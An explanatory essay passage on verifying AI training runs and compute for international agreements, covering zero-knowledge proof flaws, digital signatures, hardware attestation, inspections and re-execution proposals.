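The Trail of Bits circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates, and it broke a rule that every quantum circuit must obey. The proof system worked correctly, and nobody had solved a hard problem. Google patched the program, and the flaw did not affect Google's scientific claims.

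Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs shift the need for trust rather than remove it, in this case from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems. Its researcher found the faults only because Google had published the program with good documentation. This is a strong argument for also publishing the program behind a proof of training, even if the developer would rather keep its procedure secret.

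Secrecy can also make it impossible to tell whether anyone has exploited a fault. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* describes an error in the equations behind Orchard, one of Zcash's private payment pools. Taylor Hornby discovered the error on 29 May 2026. It had been there since 2022 and could have let attackers create counterfeit coins unnoticed. Because the payments are private, nobody can tell from the records whether this happened. A regulator who discovered a missing equation in a training proof would likewise be unable to tell whether any earlier proof of that type had exploited it.

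Proofs of training have had such faults too. Sharma found that the verifier for linear regression did not check whether the prediction errors used in training matched the committed labels, and added the check. Zcash published a computer-checked proof, with more than 2,700 theorems, that the rules of its replacement pool do not allow anyone to create money. The same approach could show that a set of equations describes gradient descent, but not that the regulator had asked for the right procedure.

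### Who, when and on which machine

A valid proof of training does not identify the developer. To identify itself, the developer adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key.

Schnorr signatures, which the 2013 catalogue lists as a use of the discrete-logarithm problem, show how this works. In the group of powers of 2 modulo 23, let the developer's private key be 3 and its public key $2^3 = 8$. To sign a proof, the developer picks a random number, say 4, and computes $R = 2^4 = 16$. It then hashes $R$ together with the proof. If the result is 2, the signature consists of $R$ and

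$$s = 4 + 2 \cdot 3 = 10$$

Anyone can check that $2^{10}$ equals $16 \cdot 8^2$ modulo 23, since both are 1,024. Someone who could compute the discrete logarithm of 8 could learn the private key and sign anything in the developer's name.

A hash-based proof of training with an elliptic-curve signature would be only partly safe from quantum computers. An attacker could not forge the training claim, but could forge the signature and attach another developer's name to the claim. Quantum-resistant replacements for the signature include the lattice-based standard ML-DSA and schemes built only from hash functions. Harack and colleagues expect the extra computation to be minor compared with the scale of the AI systems involved.

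Publishing a hash of the proof shows that the proof existed by a certain date, but the proof could be much older. To set an earliest date, the developer can order the training data using random numbers from a public, dated source, as ZKAudit does. Nobody could have known that order before the numbers came out, so the training run in the proof must have happened between the two dates.

A proof also does not show where the computation took place. Hardware attestation can show this through a signature from the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how this works on NVIDIA's H100. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into the chip, the chip starts only with firmware that carries a valid signature, and it can then send others a signed report on its state to check. If a chip signs with an elliptic-curve scheme, an attacker with a large quantum computer could forge its reports,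 and keys fused into millions of chips are much harder to replace than keys stored in software.

Attackers may not need a quantum computer to forge a chip's reports. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all security guarantees if someone extracts the attestation key from even one chip, because that person could sign reports about computations that never ran on that chip. Harack and colleagues also see serious open questions about keys stored on chips. For a registry that inspectors rarely update, they mention the low-tech alternative of covering each chip with adhesive glitter and photographing the pattern.

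### What governance proposals expect from proofs

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP recommends using the US dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. An international agreement to pace this research would need evidence about all the gaps described above, and each source of evidence has a weakness.

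| Method | Whom or what the verifier must trust | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The assumptions and the proved program | Far slower than the computation itself |
| Repeating the computation | The auditor or a jointly guarded facility | Somebody must process the data and weights |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker and its keys | One stolen key can undermine it |
| Physical inspection | The inspectors | Cannot show what a chip has computed |

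*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), which tested zero-knowledge audits of AI systems, describes full proofs as several orders of magnitude slower than running the model. For trusted hardware, it cites slowdowns of only 1.05 to 2.13 times on two image-recognition networks. The proofs, however, do not require anyone to trust a hardware vendor.

Harack and colleagues argue that cryptography could make AI agreements easier to verify than earlier arms control agreements, because a state can demonstrate compliance without exposing its secrets. They believe that, with serious effort, states could verify rules about AI work in data centres within a few years. Their plan relies on special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked, so it doesn't depend on more efficient proofs of training. They also call the cryptography behind the internet "profoundly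 reliable", though they expect quantum computers to force the replacement of some algorithms.

They see a useful but limited role for inspectors. A person walking through a data centre would learn little that is secret, since they would mainly see the layout, equipment and cables. But there are already millions of AI chips, too many to examine often, so inspectors would check all the equipment once and return for random visits or after repairs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put more weight on physical inspections, noting that these can often replace ideal technical solutions, many of which are not yet feasible.

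Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, none of which is a zero-knowledge proof. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that copy data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. These could start soonest, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that it will still be possible to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

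Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with risks from advanced AI, gives the most explicit ranking. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* makes re-execution plan A and zero-knowledge proofs plan B, "if and when they mature". Under plan A, devices on the network cables would hash all traffic entering and leaving a group of servers and send only the hashes to the other country, which could later challenge a random selection of them. The operator would then feed the original data into a sealed facility on its own site, where at least three computer systems, one belonging to each side and one to a third party, would repeat the work. A result would leave the facility only if all their outputs match.

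Cankaya does not expect rival states to rely on keys inside chips. A government may doubt that a foreign manufacturer could resist pressure from its home government, and researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip in ways that are hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

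Re-execution has a political difficulty that a valid proof would avoid. When a repeated computation gives a different result, the cause may be cheating, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. If inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will destroy the agreement, but excusing too many could let cheating go undetected. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

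It is uncertain whether governments will want any of this. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, argues that verification technology would let the two countries slow down together without trusting each other, though the company works on such technology and so has an interest in that conclusion. Chatham House, the British policy institute, is more doubtful. It thinks the United States has little reason to restrain its own industry by treaty, lists China's resistance to verification as an obstacle, and thinks lasting rules may emerge only after a crisis. Negotiators would then have little time, which supports Cankaya's requirement that the equipment use existing components and be ready to install within weeks or months.
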